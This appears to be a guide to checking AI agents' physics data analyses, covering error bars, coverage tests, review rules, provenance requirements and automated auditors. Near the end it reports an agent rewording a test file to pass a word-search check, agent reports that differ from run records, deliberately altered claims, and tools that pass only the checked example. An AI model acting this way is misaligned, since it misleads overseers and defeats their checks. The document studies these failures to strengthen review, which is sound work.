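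A hand estimate can check error bars as well as values. The student measured her lowest and highest voltages at currents 4 milliamperes apart, and each voltage is uncertain by 1.0 millivolt. Those two points alone give her resistance an uncertainty of √2 × 1.0/4, or 0.35 ohms. The other three points can reduce that only slightly, so the correct 0.32 ohms is plausible, but the 0.1 ohms that an agent gets by omitting the square root from the fit's error formula is too small.

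In the Monte Carlo check, the reviewer needs to know how closely the two uncertainties should agree. For a roughly normal result, the standard deviation of N draws has a fractional uncertainty of 1/√(2N), which is 0.7% for 10,000 draws. A 5% difference is therefore too large to be sampling noise, and comes from either a mistake or a function that curves too much for the derivative method. The reviewer still has to check the input uncertainties separately.

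A reviewer can double the error bars to check whether a fitting routine uses their absolute sizes. If every input σ doubles, the uncertainty on the student's resistance should double too, from 0.32 to 0.63 ohms. With curve_fit's default setting, it stays at 0.25 ohms because the routine uses only the relative sizes of the error bars. To test the weights, the reviewer can double the σ of one point that lies off the curve. The curve should move away from that point, and if it moves closer, the weights are inverted.

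For the independent fit, Reed and colleagues recommend using a separate agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning, and preferably a different model. They also recommend testing a fit on data that was not used to make it. In one of their projects, an agent tried 101 models of the light emitted by a defect in a crystal, measured at five laser powers. It refitted the promising models five times, leaving out a different laser power each time, and compared their predictions with the omitted data. Six models each fit the data more closely than any earlier model, so a reviewer who looked only at the size of the residuals would have chosen them. The agent passed over all six, five of them because they predicted the omitted data worse.

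When comparing several results with published values, the reviewer should look at the signs of the pulls as well as their sizes. Zhou built an agent pipeline for X-ray astronomy and tested it on Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. All 14 quantities were within three standard uncertainties of the published values. But the ten that described how strongly the X-rays were polarised were all low, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard uncertainties. The pipeline reported this offset but did not find its cause. A companion paper traced it to how the analysis weighted individual events. Both analyses used the same observations, so adding their uncertainties in quadrature made the disagreement look smaller than it was.

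### A coverage test

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. To measure it for the student's experiment, a reviewer can:

1. choose a true resistance, say 100 ohms, and calculate the five voltages
2. multiply all five by one random scale factor with a standard deviation of 0.5%, then add separate noise of 1.0 millivolt to each
3. run the agent's script on the simulated file without changing it
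4. record whether the reported interval contains 100 ohms
5. repeat this for 1,000 simulated files

An interval of one standard uncertainty either side should contain the true value 68.3% of the time, so the expected count is 683. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.683 × 0.317) = 14.7

and anything from about 650 to 710 is unremarkable.

| Error bars in the script | Expected count out of 1,000 |
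|---|---|
| Correct | 683 |
| 10% too small | 632 |
| Half the proper size | 383 |
| Twice the proper size | 954 |
| Calibration omitted | 407 |

If the error bars are half the proper size, the number of simulated files whose error bars contain the true value will be about 20 standard deviations too low. A mistake that large would be visible even with 100 simulated files, because the expected count would be 38 instead of 68, with a standard deviation of about 5.

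The same 1,000 results also test for bias. Their average should be within about 0.04 ohms of the true value, which is twice the average's standard uncertainty of 0.6/√1,000. An analysis that ignored large errors in the current would fail this test, because those errors flatten the fitted line.

Checking coverage can also reveal a poor choice of settings. If the reviewer leaves out the scale error to test only the fit, about 609 of the intervals will contain the true value with curve_fit's default setting, because the scatter of only five points often gives too small an error bar.

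A coverage test includes only the errors that someone puts into the simulation. If the simulated voltmeter has a perfect scale, a script that omits the calibration error will still score 683. An agent that overlooked the calibration certificate would probably leave that error out of its own simulation too, so the reviewer should write the list of errors to simulate. Likewise, to check whether the intervals keep their coverage when the model omits a physical effect, the reviewer has to simulate data that include the effect and fit them with the simpler model.

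The finished script may also leave out decisions that the agent made after looking at the data, such as which outliers to drop. Testing those decisions requires having the agent repeat the whole task with new simulated data. This is expensive, but 20 runs are enough to find a serious problem. If the error bars are correct, about 14 of the 20 one-sigma intervals should contain the true value, give or take 2, compared with only about 8 if the error bars are half the proper size.

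### The review rules in the MIT study

Moreno and colleagues had agents review the collider analyses at each stage. One reviewer acted as an outside physicist. It saw the original request and the work, but not the methodology, the checklists or earlier reviews, so it could not just confirm that the work followed the rules. Another compared the work line by line with the field's conventions and with published analyses. Others suggested improvements or checked the figures, references and layout. An arbiter agent read all the reviews and decided whether the work passed, needed revision or needed a human.

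Ten conditions raised an automatic red flag, which the arbiter could not downgrade. They included:

- a reduced chi-squared above 5
- a fit that did not converge
- a prediction with zero uncertainty
- a negative number of events
- a systematic variation of more than 100%
- a pull above 3 on a systematic parameter

"Pull" has a different meaning in the last of these. A collider fit treats each systematic uncertainty as a parameter with an expected value and an assumed uncertainty. The pull is how far the fit moves the parameter from its expected value, divided by the assumed uncertainty.

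Rules like these are easy to apply and catch gross failures, but a fixed limit on reduced chi-squared is a poor test of fit. With 100 degrees of freedom, a value of 2 has a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, so something is almost certainly wrong, but the value passes because it is far below the limit of 5. With one degree of freedom, a value above 5 occurs by chance one time in forty. The rule also has no lower limit. With 15 degrees of freedom, a reduced chi-squared of 0.1 or less occurs by chance about four times in a million, and it would pass. The agents' own values of 0.35 to 0.56 for the jet measurement were not flagged either.

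A better rule would flag any p-value below 0.001 or above 0.999, which catches both the 2 and the 0.1. With many thousands of points, the lower threshold will also flag misfits too small to matter, so a reviewer still has to look at the residuals.

The limit on pulls has a similar weakness, because a large assumed uncertainty makes every pull small. In the Higgs analysis, the agents originally assigned a 35% uncertainty to the top-quark background, so even a shift to the value they later measured would have been a pull of only −1. The limit also didn't apply to the Z width, whose pull of −3.4 came from comparing it with the published value.

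Before asking a human to approve unblinding, the agents developed the analysis on simulated data, then ran it on a random 10% of the blinded data. This stage can reveal a crash or a large mismatch but not much else, because statistical uncertainties are 3.2 times as large with a tenth of the data. A discrepancy of three standard deviations in the full sample would typically be less than one in the 10% sample. The human then received a summary, a seven-item checklist, the arbiter's decision and the results so far, and could approve, ask for changes or stop the analysis. The agents wrote the summary, so its value depends on whether the human also opens the files behind it.

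The review caught errors, including the unsupported claim that the jet measurement excluded the standard simulations. But it did not prevent the faulty goodness-of-fit test or ensure that the agents fixed every problem they had diagnosed. Moreno and colleagues chose the number of reviewers and rounds by judgement and left a systematic comparison to future work, so nobody knows which parts of the system are worth the computation they require.

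### Requiring a source for every number

Tracing reported numbers back to their source is worthwhile because reports often differ from the work behind them. Fei and colleagues found that the report differed from the record of the run in 484 of 800 cases. A provenance system automates the tracing by recording which code and data produced each output.

Reed and colleagues include checking an analysis before accepting it among the ten principles they published in October 2026 for agents in experimental physics. Their software, PhysKit, archives every experiment with its code, settings and input data. Before a long search, the user approves the goal and the program that scores the results. PhysKit tests that program on cases with known answers and then locks it so the agent can't change it later. When the agent writes the final report, it must recompute the important values from the saved files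 instead of copying them. Reed and colleagues say that, in their experience, PhysKit greatly reduces the work of auditing agents, but they leave measuring its benefits for later.

Zhou's pipeline, from November 2026, rejects any report that contains a number without an accepted source. Each number must appear in the recorded output of an approved analysis tool or in the user's request, or the report must give its location in a cited paper. Output from failed runs, simulated data or code that an agent typed outside the approved tools does not count.

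With less capable models in the main roles, the pipeline recovered 12 of the 14 Cygnus X-1 quantities in each of three runs and reported the other two as not measured. In one run, an agent had calculated the two missing values outside the approved tools, and the report left them out. Reporting a value as not measured is much better than inventing one, but there were no matching runs without the rule, so its effect on invented numbers is unknown.

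A number with a known provenance can still be wrong. In a survey of six black-hole systems, the pipeline reported a correlation of 0.947 between the polarisation of the X-rays and their hardness, the balance of high-energy to low-energy X-rays. Gas had absorbed much of the low-energy light from one system, which made two of its observations look harder than they were and contributed to the correlation. The pipeline did not detect the problem, and its provenance rule could not catch it because the 0.947 was the output of an approved tool. The rule also accepts a number copied from the wrong place in the right file, which was the most common fault in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked by hand.

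#### Testing the tools

Provenance is therefore only as reliable as the approved tools. When an agent writes a new tool, Zhou's pipeline checks it automatically, including by running its tests twice and searching for phrases that often accompany invented values. A language model from a different company then reviews the code. Zhou planted 65 defects to measure how well this works.

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the reviewer | Got through |
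|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tool's tests expose | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as a fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing files or descriptions | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Designed to evade the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With the reviewer switched off, 46 of the 65 defects got through. The reviewer has the clearest measured benefit of any safeguard covered here, but this result probably overstates it somewhat, because 11 of the 15 wrong results that the tests missed were based on errors the pipeline's reviewer had already objected to in earlier work.

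The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. Suppose one in ten of the new tools it reviews has a serious defect. At these rates, only about 16% of the tools it rejects would have a serious defect, and more than 99% of the tools it approves would have none. If real defects resemble the planted ones, a rejection is therefore weak evidence of a serious defect, while an approval is fairly strong evidence that there is none. In most of the mistaken rejections, the reviewer did identify real weaknesses in the code or its tests. Of the eight models that Zhou tried as reviewers, the three that caught the most defects also rejected the most changes that had no planted defect.

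The approved tools also included human-written code that had not gone through these checks. A human reported that this code dropped one of the telescope's three detectors and added uncertainties where it should have added variances. For three equal uncertainties, adding them this way makes the error bar √3 times too large, so a coverage test would find the true value inside the error bar about 917 times in 1,000 instead of 683.

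### What automated reviewers can see

Automated reviewers do much better when they have the record of the work as well as the report. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, took 50 claims from a report by their own research agent and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They asked an auditing agent to find the altered claims. Its F1 score, which is high only if the agent finds most of the altered claims and raises few false alarms, was 0.965 out of 1 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

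The way a system organises its records also affects how well auditors can check its claims. Auditors did less well on two other research agents, which kept their records in notebooks or a single working folder. One altered claim raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it.

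People also benefit from an auditing agent. In a second experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors that Queen and colleagues had inserted into an agent-written paper. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the auditing agent and the full record. The group with the agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched an inserted error, while the group without it reported 21, one of which matched. The groups were tiny, and the inserted errors misrepresented the code or the logs, which this kind of auditor can look up. The experiment does not show how well the auditor would find a wrong assumption in the analysis itself.

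Evidence from a much larger study also favours reviewers that run code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection was therefore almost no evidence of whether the authors had dealt with the flaw.

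One agent turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Nearly a quarter of the criticisms that overturned a conclusion had therefore been called minor, and reading alone would not have shown which criticisms mattered. A user who receives an automated review can do the same on a small scale by asking for the analysis to be rerun for each objection, with the disputed step changed.

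The agents could run the code but were not good at interpreting the results. They linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them, and according to Maier, audits of headline findings reproduced every claim tested. Yet 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. A physicist would make the same mistake by reporting that a detector has no drift because the measured drift was 0.5 ± 0.4 units per day. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which checks agent-written papers against their code, warns that a paper can match its code even when the analysis rests on flawed assumptions.

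Agents can also pass a check without fixing the problem it is meant to catch. In Zhou's pipeline, one agent was told not to generate data for its tests, then told to add a test that used made-up values. The automatic check rejected the test file because it contained the word "synthetic". The agent reworded the text, and the reviewer approved the test with the made-up values still in it. These values were legitimate test data, but rewording would also have got a harmful fabrication past the word search.

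### Tools that work only once

A correct answer on one file does not show that the code behind it is right. Zhou cites a benchmark from *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) in which 215 of 222 tools written by an agent gave wrong results on every new input. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write tools for converting data and for numerical work such as curve fitting. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then ran each saved tool on 10 to 22 inputs that the model had not seen. Hand-written tools passed all 16 sets of tests, which shows that the tests were passable.

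During the original sessions, an automatic check covered only the answer to each task, so a tool could pass even if it worked only on the example the agent was given. In a separate trial with a larger model, Claude Sonnet, one session scored 95% while relying on a binary-file decoder that failed on every new input.

Many of the 215 tools had probably failed visibly already, since the small model completed only about a third of its checked tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the same sessions three times with largely similar results, so the 222 tools are weaker evidence than 222 independent ones would be. Current leading models would presumably do far better, but the check is just as useful for them. Before using an agent's fitting function on a second data set, a user should run it on a file that the agent has never seen and whose answer the user already knows.
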